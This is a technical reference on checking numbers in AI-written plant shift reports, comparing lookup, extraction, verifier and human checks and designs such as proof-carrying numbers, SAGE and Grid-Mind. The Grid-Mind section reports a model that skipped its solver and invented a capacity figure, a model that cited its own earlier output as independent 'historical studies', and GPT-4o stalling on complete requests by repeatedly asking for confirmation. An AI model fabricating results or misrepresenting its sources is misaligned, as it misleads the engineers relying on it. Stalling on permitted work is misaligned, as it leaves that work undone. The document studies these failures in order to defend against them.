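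Weather services use numbers to define the words they use for pressure changes. In the Met Office's reports, pressure is "rising slowly" if it has gained 0.1 to 1.5 hPa in three hours, and "rising very rapidly" if it has gained more than 6.0 hPa. Those limits suit only the atmosphere, so each channel needs its own. Pump A's pressure rose from 6.1 to 6.2 bar in an hour, a gain of 100 hPa, which is far above the Met Office's limit for "rising very rapidly" but which an operator might not mention.

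The definition of "steady" must also cover the readings between the endpoints. In a weather code table published by EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite agency, "steady" means that pressure is the same as three hours ago, and a rise followed by a fall has a separate code. A bearing temperature that goes from 68 to 75 °C and back has no net change, but an engineer would not call it steady. A better rule for a plant is that the highest and lowest readings in the period differ by no more than a set amount. Pump B's bearing temperature was steady between 13:00 and 14:00 under a limit of 1 °C, but not under a limit of 0.5 °C.

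### Checking 3.4 and 810

In the pump report, the 3.4 °C rise fails the check because the temperature of pump B's bearing rose by 64.9 − 64.1 = 0.8 °C. The program should round its result before comparing it with the reported number, because floating-point arithmetic gives a value very slightly different from 0.8.

The combined flow of 810 m³/h passes this check. For the check, the channel list should record which channels can be added together, such as the two flows but not the two pressures.

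The checker could still mistake the final zero in 810 for a sign of rounding. If it assumes the number was rounded to the nearest ten, it accepts anything from 805 to 815, including the 811 m³/h from 13:00, and can't distinguish between the readings for the two hours. The flow meters read to 1 m³/h, so the checker should use that resolution unless the text has a word such as "about".

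## Which checks catch which errors, and how to combine them

Lookup, extraction, learned verifiers and recalculation miss different errors, so a plant will probably want more than one. The best way to choose would be to run them all on the same labelled reports. Researchers have rarely done this, and the fullest comparison, from 2021, used basketball stories.

### Four teams and 30 test stories

Thomson and Reiter ran the comparison as a shared task, in which several research teams work on the same problem with the same data. Each team got 60 stories with human-labelled errors to develop its checker, then ran the checker on 30 new ones. Three neural systems of the time had generated the stories. The test stories contained 622 errors, and the published recall figures imply that about 224 of these were wrong numbers.

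The labels are reliable. Thomson and colleagues later had four people recheck 796 labels on which the original annotators had not fully agreed, drawn from all 90 stories. A majority of the four confirmed all but 37.

Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University entered the classifier by Kasner, Mille and Dušek, which reads each sentence alongside related facts and labels every word. The National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL) trained a classifier to predict what each number measured, such as points or rebounds. It also wrote rules for names and words that used journalists' stories about the same games. A plant has no similar source. Eurecom turned claims into queries on the game data. Laval University's program looked up names and numbers in the data's rows and columns. The university entered twice, once with the program alone and once with a person who used the program's marks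 as a guide.

| Checker | Number errors: recall | Number errors: precision | Name errors: recall | Word errors: recall | All errors: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-labelling classifier | 77.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 51.4% | 69.1% |
| NIJL | 69.6% | 41.9% | 35.8% | 35.0% | 52.3% |
| Laval, program only | 44.2% | 35.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 50.3% |
| Eurecom | 20.5% | 32.9% | 0% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Laval, program and one person | 86.2% | 88.1% | 92.0% | 67.9% | 84.1% |

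NIJL's program found almost as many wrong numbers as the word-labelling classifier, but 58% of its number flags were false alarms. None of the programs found any context errors, such as wording that puts a player on the wrong team.

These results are dated, because the checkers predate current language models and the stories had about 21 errors each, far more than a current model would make. They are still useful for showing how different methods fail on the same text.

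### The 84 errors that every program missed

Thomson and Reiter sorted the 84 errors that no program found according to the kind of sentence each was in. The last column adds a similar statement from a shift report.

| Kind of sentence | Errors | Example from the stories | Similar statement about pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27 | Eric Gordon's points, assist, rebound and steal credited to Buddy Hield | Pump A's whole set of readings credited to pump B |
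| Comparison | 26 | One team "out-scoring" another 28-28 | "Pump A's flow exceeded pump B's, 412 to 412" |
| "Only other" | 14 | The "only other" player on a team with ten or more points | "The only other bearing above 65 °C" |
| Facts from outside the game | 11 | An average over earlier games | "The highest temperature this week" |
| Group of players | 6 | A wrongly described duo | "Both standby pumps" |

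The Hield sentence should worry a plant most, because all its numbers belong together and only the name is wrong. The "only other" sentences are also hard to check, because a program has to find every player on the team with ten or more points and confirm that the story has already mentioned the rest.

Few of the 84 errors that all four programs missed were wrong numbers. Errors in ordinary numbers, such as 28 or "five", made up 33% of all the test errors (about 205) but only 8% of those 84 (about 7). Together, the four programs therefore flagged about 97% of these wrong numbers, although the best single program found only 78% of all number errors.

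This is close to what would happen if the programs failed independently. Multiplying their four miss rates for number errors (0.223 × 0.304 × 0.558 × 0.795) gives 3.0%, or about 6 of the 205. For all 622 errors, the same calculation gives 42 missed by every program, half the actual count of 84. Some kinds of error, such as misleading context, were hard for every method to detect.

Combining the programs also produces many false alarms. Judging by the published precision figures, the word-labelling classifier wrongly flagged about 58 numbers, NIJL about 216, Laval about 183 and Eurecom about 94. If someone had reviewed every number flagged by any program, between 28% and 50% of the flags would have been right, depending on how many false alarms the programs shared.

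### Newer models on other texts

Thomson and colleagues invited other researchers to test checkers on their data, but a search in December 2026 found no published test of a newer language model on the 30 test stories. Any such test would need care, because the labels have been public for years and a model may have seen them in training. *Input Matters* (2025) reuses the labelling method, but on new basketball summaries written by language models, with people marking the errors.

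In the closest later test, Kasner and colleagues compared the errors that language models and crowdworkers marked in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. On average, the six models' marks covered 31 to 46% of the text in each crowdworker's mark. This overlap is a poor estimate of the models' error recall because many of the crowdworkers' marks were wrong.

Two studies tested checkers by inserting errors into scientific papers. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 inserted errors, including 67% of those in formulas, 62% of those in tables and figures, and 56% of those in ordinary text. People reviewed 316 of its flags on unaltered papers and confirmed 83% of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. A plant's checker should have an easier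 job, because it can compare the text with a log.

### Recall by kind of error

The next table brings together the main recall figures in this reference.

| Kind of error | Check | Error recall | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly real values from the wrong place | Lookup in all files | 6% | Alfaqeeh and colleagues |
| The same errors | Lookup with word overlap | 85% | Alfaqeeh and colleagues |
| Claim that the cited page doesn't support | Learned verifier | 97–99% | Qian and colleagues |
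| Wrong answer containing a figure | Lookup in whole filing | 4% | Tesseract Academy |
| The same errors | Lookup on cited page | 57% | Tesseract Academy |
| Wrong number in a basketball story | Relation extractor | 34% | Thomson and Reiter, 2020 |
| Wrong number in a basketball story | Word-labelling classifier | 78% | Thomson and Reiter, 2021 |
| Altered figure in financial statements | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | Panda |
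| Wrong numeric claim in an article | Database queries | 71% | Jo and colleagues |
| False statement with "all", "most" or "no" | Generated functions | 92% | Eida and colleagues |
| Planted error in a paper's table or figure | AI checker | 62% | *To Err Is Human* |
| Planted error in news text, no source data | GPT-5.4 | 39% | Iwamoto and colleagues |
| Wrong word in a basketball story | Word-labelling classifier | 51% | Thomson and Reiter, 2021 |
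| Misleading context in a basketball story | Any of four programs | 0% | Thomson and Reiter, 2021 |

The two lookup comparisons support the safest conclusions because each used the same texts and labels for both scopes. The other rows can't be ranked against each other, even where the checks look similar.

One obstacle is that the studies define errors differently. For example, a number with no basis in the data counts as correct in the study of basketball stories if it happens to be true, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues would count it as an error.

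The tasks differ too. Panda's models looked for conflicts within a set of accounts, whereas GPT-5.4 had only the news article. A plant's checker has a log to compare against, but may have to deal with hundreds of similar readings. Some of the errors in the table occurred naturally and researchers inserted the others, so the results depend partly on which kinds they chose to insert.

Finally, the share of items with errors ranged from 12% of the claims in Jo and colleagues' test to 59% of Panda's financial statements. By definition, recall doesn't depend on this share, but a checker tuned for a high share of errors tends to flag more, as the word-labelling classifier did after training on stories with more planted errors.

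High recall can also come from flagging too much. The lookup with 85% recall failed to confirm 40% of the correct numbers. In the study by Qian and colleagues, the text-only checker caught over 99% of the errors but also flagged nearly half of the correct claims.

### Precision when errors are rare

The word-labelling classifier's precision of 75% depended on the stories containing many errors. The table shows how a plant's check with the same recall, 77.7%, would handle 1,000 numbers if its false-alarm rate were 2%. The 2% is an assumption because the shared task reports precision instead.

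| Wrong numbers in 1,000 | Errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.3 | 19.4 | 55% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 19.9 | 10% |

In the second case, if each report contains 40 numbers, the operator sees roughly one flag per report, but a flag marks a real error only about once every 11 reports. To get back to 55% precision, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2%.

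Some false alarms are easy to prevent. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tested models on financial documents, reports that GPT-4o flagged "2025" as an invalid date in a sentence about a first-quarter 2025 report. In the study by Kasner and colleagues, models marked rounded values as misleading and sometimes reported that wind data were missing when they weren't. GPT-4o left 5% of the texts unmarked, while the crowdworkers left 29% unmarked. The researchers suggest more detailed guidelines for cases like rounding. Misread data is harder to fix, and a program should check the log whenever a model flags a reading as missing.

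### Four checks on one shift report

For an operator's shift report, the checks can run in order of increasing effort: a scoped lookup, an extraction-based checker, a learned verifier and then a person. The next table compares the rule-based checks on the eight faulty sentences from the first section. Its results apply if each check interprets the sentence correctly and the lookups allow for rounding.

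| Fault in the report | Lookup in whole log, same unit | Lookup in named channel | Comparison of full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A's bearing at 73.9 °C (invented) | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Pump B's pressure at 6.2 bar (pump A's reading) | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Pump A's flow at 415 m³/h at 14:00 (13:00 reading) | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Pump A's pressure at 6.2 kPa (should be bar) | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
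| Combined flow of 398 m³/h (pump B alone) | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Pump A's bearing up 4.4 °C (should be 3.4) | Flags it, but would flag 3.4 too | Flags it, but would flag 3.4 too | Catches it |
| Pump B's bearing at about 64 °C (should be 65) | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Pump A's flow "rose" to 412 m³/h (it fell) | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the record includes direction |

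The lookups miss the rounding error because pump B's bearing was at 64.1 °C an hour earlier, which does round to 64.

On paper, comparing full records makes the lookup unnecessary. But the comparison relies on an extractor, which may change "pump B" to "pump A" and so hide an error. A lookup that finds the equipment name by exact matching doesn't make that mistake. The checks could work on the pump report as follows:

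1. The lookup takes each number that the text presents as a plain reading and searches the readings of the named pump in the same unit. It flags 71.4 °C and 6.2 mm/s, and leaves the 3.4 °C rise and the combined flow of 810 m³/h to the next check.
2. A language model that can't see the readings turns each statement into a record, and ordinary code compares it with the log or does the calculation. This flags 71.4, 3.4 and 6.2, and passes 810.
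3. A model from another developer reads the log and fills in the report's numbers from it, without seeing the originals. If it reads the log correctly, it disagrees with the same three numbers. It then reads the full sentences for faults in the wording, such as a wrong "rose".
4. A person compares the flagged numbers with the log and reads the rest of the report.

A number should go to the person if any of the programs flags it. If each program instead cleared some numbers so that the next had fewer to check, an error would be missed whenever one program wrongly cleared it.

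In the tests above, recall was 57.4% for the lookup, 69.6% for the extraction-based checker and 77.7% for the learned verifier. These figures come from different texts, so combining them only illustrates the effect. Suppose again that 30 of 1,000 numbers are wrong, and that the programs fail independently. If a number reaches the person only when all three programs flag it, they catch 0.574 × 0.696 × 0.777 = 31% of the errors and miss about 21. If one flag is enough, they miss 0.426 × 0.304 × 0.223 = 2.9%, or about one error.

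The programs may also miss the same errors. In the worst case, the weaker two catch nothing that the best one misses, so 22.3% of the errors get through. The table compares these two cases when a flag from any one program is enough and each program has a false-alarm rate of 2%. It also includes a person who reads the whole report against the log and catches an estimated 85% of errors (explained below).

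| Per 1,000 numbers, 30 of them wrong | Failures independent | Failures together |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that no program flags | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| False alarms | 57 | 19 |
| Precision of the combined flags | 34% | 55% |
| Errors left after the person has read everything | 0.1 | 4.5 |

The last row assumes that the person recognises every flagged error. In the right-hand column, the person also tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the programs. The rate of missed errors therefore ranges from one in about 7,700 numbers to one in about 220, even though each check performs the same on its own.

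### Which checks fail together

The four programs in the shared task used different methods, and on ordinary numbers they failed almost independently. Language models doing the same job are much less independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges.

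A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

This gives about 2.2 for the nine judges and 3.5 for the ten, which match the published estimates. Three verifiers with a correlation of 0.39 would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. The formula describes how much information the judges' votes provide, so it doesn't directly give how many errors they all miss.

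Using better models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 items on which another kind of judging model was confidently wrong. Three language models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts on those items, compared with an expected 121. One explanation in the paper is that the instructions clearly supported one answer but the human label was different.

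Using more models can still catch more errors. In Litvak's test, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best system alone. The seven they all missed were pieces of information he had deleted from the papers. But he didn't measure false alarms, and the combined results would include those from every system.

For a plant, this favours one lookup, one extraction-based checker and one learned verifier over three prompted models. Even these share some source data and assumptions. If the log labels hourly averages by the start of the hour and everyone assumes the label marks the end, all three programs will compare the text with the wrong hour. If the channel list gives the wrong sensor for a bearing, they will all accept that sensor's reading.

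The plant can measure the overlap by running all the checks on one labelled test set and counting the errors they all miss. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share before choosing how to combine their votes. Multiplying the separate miss rates, as in the independent case above, can make a combination look several times safer than it is.

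### What people notice

The estimate that a person catches 85% of errors comes from another experiment by Thomson and colleagues. They planted 355 simple errors in 40 basketball stories written by journalists, for example by changing a number by up to 30%. Three annotators read each story, and at least two of them found 94% of the errors. If each annotator independently finds a share *p* of the errors, the chance that at least two find a given error is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This equals 94% when *p* is about 85%.

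Operators may do worse than the annotators, who had passed a test, were paid to find errors, and read stories with about nine planted errors each. An operator reads a report to learn what happened on the last shift and may go weeks without seeing a wrong number.

Reviewers who already know the facts can catch errors more easily. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can check a note against memory, but an operator can't do that for a bearing temperature nobody looked at, so the review screen should show the log entry beside each flagged number. According to *For the record*, omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

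Laval's two entries in the shared task show how much a person can add. The program alone found about 99 of the 224 wrong numbers (44% recall), and the program and person together found about 193. At least 94 of those must have come from the person's own reading of the stories, because reviewing only the program's flags could not have raised recall. The person also cut false alarms from about 183 to 26.

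But reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Laval's program flagged half of the statements that the annotators had labelled as impossible to check, and only 24% were still flagged after the person's review. The equivalent in a shift report would be a number with no supporting record, such as the 6.2 mm/s vibration figure, which an operator might let through because it looks normal. The reviewer should have to point to a log entry or a calculation before clearing a flag.

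Automatic checks may also make people read less carefully. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on overreliance on machines, cites an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. None of this research involved generated reports, but the same effect would matter in the example above. A person who reads everything and catches 85% of the 30 errors misses 4.5. If the same person trusts the programs and looks only at flagged numbers, the plant misses 6.7 when the programs fail together, which is more than it would miss without the programs.

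Too many false alarms can lead people to ignore flags. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the cry-wolf phenomenon, in which frequent false alarms reduce operators' trust and operators respond more slowly or less often. In hospitals, 80 to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, according to studies cited in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*. The check with 10% precision in the earlier example would fall within that range, since 90% of its flags would be false.

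The evidence on false alarms is mixed, though. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warning sounds. Some of the earlier driving studies it cites found that compliance fell as false alarms increased, while others found little difference. So nobody can say how precise the flags on a shift report must be for operators to keep reading them, and a plant would have to watch how its own staff respond.

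Operators also have work other than reviewing flags. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, list alerts and incident handovers among the growing burdens on people who run computer networks. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* names closely connected equipment and small fluctuations as common causes of unhelpful alarms in control rooms. Flags on a report can be unhelpful for similar reasons. The flags on 71.4 °C and 3.4 °C come from one mistake, much like alarms from connected equipment, so the operator should see them as one item. A harmless rounding error is like a small fluctuation and can wait for a weekly review.

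A plant could also use deliberate errors, as Thomson and colleagues did to keep their annotators alert. A supervisor could add a few false readings to review copies of old reports, flag some of them, and count how many the operators find. The flagged ones would show whether operators still take flags seriously, and the unflagged ones would show whether they still read the rest of the report.

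## Tying numbers to their source before the report is shown

The checks described so far start from a finished text and must trace each number back to its source. A system can instead control how numbers enter the text and record their origin. Older report generators did this with rules that copied every value from the data. Some recent designs let a language model write the sentences but restrict how it may state a number.

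### Generators that copied readings by rule

*Choosing the content of textual summaries of large time-series data sets* (Yu, Reiter and colleagues, 2007) describes SumTime-Turbine, a program that condensed 100 kilobytes or more of gas-turbine sensor data into a few sentences. It detected patterns, selected the most significant ones and used rules to express them in English. *Summarizing Neonatal Time Series Data* (Sripada, Reiter and colleagues) describes a prototype that summarised similar streams of readings from newborn babies in intensive care to help staff monitor the babies.

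The BabyTalk project took on the same task. Its first system, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of heart rate, blood oxygen and other signals, recorded once a second. A typical sentence is "Core Temperature (T1) = 37.0." The program took the name and the value from the same channel, so it could attribute one sensor's reading to another only if someone had written a faulty rule.

Correct values could still confuse readers. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, by Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, includes a sample BT-45 text in which an oxygen measurement "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, two sentences later, "suddenly decreased to 9.3". Both falls were in the data, but BT-45 had left out a rise to 19 between them, partly because it had correctly classified that value as a sensor fault. The program also reported a series of events using the time of the first one. If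 staff had begun trying to insert a line at 13:53 and succeeded at 14:08, BT-45 would have reported a successful insertion at 13:53, misattributing the time even though no language model was involved.

Reiter and colleagues had 35 doctors and nurses choose treatments in 24 scenarios, with three minutes for each decision. The score was the share of appropriate actions chosen minus the share of inappropriate ones. Staff averaged 0.39 with summaries written by people, 0.34 with summaries generated by BT-45 and 0.33 with graphs. BT-45's summaries were therefore about as useful as graphs but less useful than those written by people, which connected related events and described the two temperature channels together.

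BT-Nurse, a later BabyTalk system, is the closest of these to an operator's shift report. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues tested it for two months on a working ward in Edinburgh, where it summarised each twelve-hour shift in under a minute. Across 165 assessments, nurses agreed that the summary was understandable in 90%, accurate in 70% and helpful in 59%. They called the summary inaccurate in 5.5% and were neutral about its accuracy in the rest.

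The nurses' comments show the drawbacks of the rules. Nurses made 46 comments about wrong content, which was mostly caused by software bugs. For example, the program misread a database table and listed problems that staff had already resolved. They made 109 comments about missing content. BT-Nurse covered only two of the ten body systems that a full summary would include, and each further topic would have needed its own rules. Writing such rules is probably practical for a plant that wants a report on six channels. A language model is more attractive for unusual incidents, where nobody knows in advance what the report will need to cover.

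### A claim behind each number

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a middle course for systems that answer questions from databases such as the World Bank's. The model writes freely but has to link each number to a stored fact, called a claim. A claim has an ID, an indicator, an entity, a time, a value, a unit and some metadata, so it is a record with an ID. The process has four steps:

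1. A retriever fetches the relevant claims and gives them to the model. One claim might be "A7: bearing temperature, pump A, 14:00, 71.4 °C".
2. The model writes its text and encloses each number in a tag that carries the claim's ID. Solatorio calls the result a claim-bound token.
3. A verifier looks up the ID and compares the stated number with the claim's value, under a policy chosen in advance.
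4. The program that displays the text puts a mark on each number that passes ("Verified") and a warning on each number that fails ("Flagged"). A number without a tag ("Bare") gets no mark, and readers should treat it as unverified.

There are four policies, and a system can allow more than one.

| Policy | A number passes if | Passing example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the claim's value | 71.4 for 71.4 |
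| Rounded | Both values round to the same number at a set number of decimals | 71 for 71.4, at zero decimals |
| Alias | It equals the value after an approved change of scale | 0.412 thousand for 412 |
| Tolerance | It is within a set margin and the text has a word such as "about" | "About 72" for 71.4, with a margin of 1 |

A badly chosen policy can flag correct numbers or accept wrong ones. In Solatorio's worked example, the database gives the Philippines' economic growth as 5.69201612823412%. The model reasonably wrote 5.69%, but the exact policy flagged it. The rounded policy can be too lenient because it rounds the stated number as well as the true one. At zero decimals, it accepts a reported 70.6 °C when the true reading is 71.4 °C, since both round to 71. The half-unit rule described earlier avoids this.

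The design's best feature is that the display program adds the marks, so a model can't get a number marked by writing "verified" or drawing its own tick. A number without a valid ID never receives a mark. Solatorio proves these properties formally, and the proofs are short because the properties follow directly from how the verifier works. Checking requires only one lookup per number.

The proofs don't show how often the protocol would help in practice, and the paper has no measured test of it. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged their numbers with "reasonable recall" but gives no figures. Recall matters because the verifier can't check an untagged number. The protocol also can't yet verify derived numbers, such as a sum or a ratio.

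### A verified number in the wrong sentence

The guarantee is that a marked number matches a claim, and it doesn't cover the words around the number. The model that wrote the pump report could have tagged the reading it copied and left the other three numbers untagged, because no claim contains them.

| Number in the report | Tag | Display | Actual status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4 °C | Pump A's bearing, 14:00 | Verified | Wrong pump |
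| 3.4 °C | None | Bare | Wrong pump |
| 6.2 mm/s | None | Bare | Invented |
| 810 m³/h | None | Bare | Correct |

A crew that relied on 71.4, the only number with a mark of approval, would go to the wrong pump. Every property that Solatorio proves still holds, because 71.4 matches the claim in its tag. Solatorio warns that users may mistake the marks for a guarantee that the whole answer is correct, and a crew that made that mistake here would waste a trip.

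The invented vibration figure could also receive a mark if the model tagged 6.2 with the claim for pump A's pressure, because the values would match. The formal definition requires converting the stated number to the claim's unit, which should expose the error. However, the sample code stores each claim with a country, date, value and indicator but no unit, and the sample prompt leaves "USD" outside the tag. A verifier built that way would accept both 6.2 mm/s and 6.2 kPa.

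Even so, tags would make misattribution much easier to catch. An extraction-based checker has to infer from the sentence which reading 71.4 refers to. A tag already names pump A as the source, so a program only has to compare "pump A" in the tag with "pump B" in the sentence. Pronouns would remain a problem, and no study here has tested such a comparison, but a plant with a fixed list of equipment names could add it easily.

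A stricter design would have the model write only the claim's ID and let the program print the channel, time, value and unit together. If the model then wrote "Pump B is running hot", the reader would see "pump A bearing temperature, 14:00: 71.4 °C" directly after it. The prose would be about as stiff as BT-45's. Derived numbers could work the same way, with a tag that names a calculation and its inputs, such as the sum of the two flows at 14:00. Solatorio suggests this kind of extension for future work.

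A claim is also only as reliable as the log behind it. In *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026), machines sign their records so that later tampering is detectable, but a signature can't show that an instrument observed everything that happened. Their design also reports whether the records for a period are complete. In a shift report, that would help distinguish a pump with no vibration sensor from one whose readings were lost.

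### A list of permitted values

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, July 2026) describes SAGE, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them without human help. SAGE controls the numbers in its results tables in two stages. Before writing, the model receives a list of the metrics, values and comparisons it may report, and is told to leave out any spread that nobody measured. Afterwards, a program called the sanitizer compares every number in the tables with the measured values. If no measured value is within 1% of a number, the sanitizer replaces that number with three dashes.

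The list also includes rounded and percentage versions of the values and some approved calculations. Each addition makes a coincidental match more likely. A separate check rejects papers that contain no measurements or that name experimental conditions nobody ran.

SAGE would not check the pump report, because the report is prose. If the same four numbers were in a table, the sanitizer would blank only 3.4 and 810, which is no better than the digit search in the first section. If the list included differences and sums, all four would pass, and only the check on names might flag the row for vibration.

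A table allows a much better check than this. Its row and column headings usually give the channel and the hour, so a program can compare each cell with the one record it should contain.

Ma and colleagues tested SAGE on 12 research topics in machine learning, statistics, quantum computing, biology and physics. It obtained usable measurements on 11, compared with 5 for a version without its method of diagnosing failed experiments. Both versions used the sanitizer, so the comparison doesn't measure the sanitizer's value. Ma and colleagues don't report how many wrong numbers the sanitizer removed or missed.

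It does describe several failures, which are more useful to a plant than the scores:

- Eight papers went through a strict review by Claude Opus 4.8, and all eight had blank or damaged results tables. Their average score was 2.25 out of 10, though papers written before SAGE's number controls were on had also scored only 2 to 3.
- A bug in reading commas turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000". It damaged 24 correct values in one paper before the researchers fixed it.
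- The sanitizer ignored the prose, so one paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0002 in its text and a blank in the matching table cell.
- Another paper named the wrong dataset. The program had run on data about California housing, but the text credited the work to a dataset called Friedman-1.

The last failure is the two-pump problem again.

The clearest case is a biology paper whose experiment had worked. SAGE had measured a growth rate of 0.4678 per hour for *E. coli* and counted 49 active reactions. Both figures were in the text, but the sanitizer blanked them in the tables, and one table showed a blank in bold as the best result. The paper scored 5 out of 10, while the simpler system's paper on the same topic, which reported that nothing had been measured, scored 6. The scoring guide explicitly rewards honest blanks, so the penalty was for the contradiction between text and tables. Ma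 and colleagues conclude that SAGE should go back to copying by rule for the tables, filling the cells directly from the measured values.

### Sending the question to a solver

The model behind a report may also answer without consulting the data. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant for engineers who want to connect a generator or a large load to a power grid. The assistant can run several simulators, but during development one model, DeepSeek-R1, skipped them. When asked for the largest load that one point in a standard test grid could take, it answered "approximately 127 MW". The solver calculated a limit of 3.9 MW.

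The 3.9 isn't exact either. By default, the tool repeatedly halves a range of possible loads until the remaining range is narrower than 1 MW. If it started with 0 to 500 MW, as in Shamseldein's example, it would have tried 3.9 (500 ÷ 128) and then rejected 4.9. The true limit under the tool's criteria would lie between the two. This doesn't justify the 127, but printing "3.9 MW" implies more precision than the search provides.

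Grid-Mind has three defences against such answers. The prompt forbids the model to state specific values that no simulation produced. A rule-based classifier recognises questions about capacity and sends them to the solver before the model can answer. A program scans the finished answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW", and adds a warning if it finds one and no simulation has run in that turn.

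The last condition makes the scan weak because once the model has run any relevant simulation, every number in its answer counts as grounded, including ones it made up. In a plant, this would be like trusting a whole shift report because the model had opened the log. Shamseldein acknowledges that the scan doesn't trace individual numbers and may miss unusual phrasing.

Grid-Mind's main test had 50 requests on a simulated grid with 118 connection points. The assistant, using DeepSeek-V3 as its model, chose the right tool for 84% of them. It passed 49 of 56 conversations in a second set. These results mostly measure whether the assistant takes the right action, so they don't give the share of wrong numbers that its number check catches.

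In a smaller experiment, Shamseldein put eight capacity questions to each of two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with and without the classifier and the scan. Neither model fabricated a number in either condition, because both ran the solver every time, so the experiment couldn't show that these defences prevent fabrication. Eight answers without a fabrication rule out only a fabrication rate above about 31%, with 95% confidence (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). If the experiment counted fabrications by the scan's rule, the count for these questions had to be zero, because the scan never flags a number after a simulation has run.

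The classifier cut DeepSeek-R1's average response time from 94 to 28 seconds and DeepSeek-V3's from 36 to 25. For a plant, speed is a good secondary reason to have a program calculate totals and averages before the model starts writing.

Shamseldein adds that nobody has compared Grid-Mind's results with the detailed studies that utilities use, and that no outside group has written its own questions to test it. The model also cited results from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", which made one simulation look like independent support for another. Grid-Mind now labels stored results to discourage this.

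### When a number fails

After a check flags a number, the system can hold the report, remove the number, replace it, or show it with a warning. The table applies each option to the sentence about pump B's bearing, assuming the check correctly found that 71.4 °C is not pump B's reading.

| Option | What the operator sees | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | No report yet | Until someone has checked it | Real warnings wait along with the error |
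| Blank | "Pump B's bearing stood at [unconfirmed]" | None | The sentence still points to pump B |
| Correct | "Pump B's bearing stood at 64.9 °C" | None | Pump A's hot bearing disappears |
| Mark | "Pump B's bearing stood at 71.4 °C [log: 64.9]" | None | The crew acts on the number anyway |

Blocking is the safest option in principle, but it can withhold correct content that the next crew needs, and a shift report usually has some. Grid-Mind's policy is to pass a case to a person if it can't ground the numbers. SAGE similarly wrote no paper on the one topic where it had no measurements, while the simpler system wrote one with unsupported claims. False alarms also cause correct reports to be blocked. If a report has 40 numbers and the check wrongly flags 2% of correct numbers, independently of one another, it will block 55% of flawless reports (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%,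 it would block 8%.

Asking the user for more information has a similar drawback. In a small trial of Grid-Mind, GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation on eight complete requests and never ran the assessment.

Blanking numbers lets the report out on time, but it removes correct numbers flagged by mistake as well as real errors, as SAGE's damaged tables show. It also leaves the misleading words in place. A crew reading "Pump B's bearing stood at [unconfirmed], up [unconfirmed] in an hour" would still conclude that pump B is warming unusually. The program should therefore remove the whole statement or none of it. It should also avoid using plain dashes as placeholders, because many readers would take them to mean that the instrument gave no reading.

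Correction is the most dangerous option for misattributed numbers, although it looks the most helpful. The program can make the sentence true by replacing 71.4 with 64.9 and 3.4 with 0.8. But the model presumably wrote the sentence because a bearing on pump A had warmed by 3.4 °C in an hour, and the corrected report no longer mentions that bearing. If the checker has misread the sentence, it can also replace a right number with a wrong one, and the operator will have no sign that anything changed.

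Automatic correction is reasonable for slips whose source is clear, such as 64 for a reading of 64.9 when both the tag and the sentence name pump B. Even then, the system should keep the original text. Having the model rewrite the sentence is no safer unless the new version is also checked, since most table errors remained after rewriting in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

Marking a doubtful number doesn't delay the report or hide anything, but it gives the operator more to review. Grid-Mind adds one general warning to an answer, so the reader has to guess which figure is doubtful. A mark beside the number, with the log's value for the named channel, is more useful. For a suspected misattribution, the program should also list the channels that have the stated value. The operator would then read "log: pump B 64.9 °C; pump A 71.4 °C" and could see that the report may have named the wrong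 pump. Nobody has tested how operators respond to such marks, and Solatorio lists user behaviour among the questions for future work.

When an operator needs the report now, it is probably best to send a table of the shift's readings and totals together with the model's text. A program prints the table directly from the log in seconds, without a language model, and the text appears below it with any numbers that failed the check marked. Blocking then makes sense only for actions that the text would trigger automatically, such as a work order for pump B. The order can wait until someone has looked at the two bearing temperatures, and the crew has the table in the meantime.
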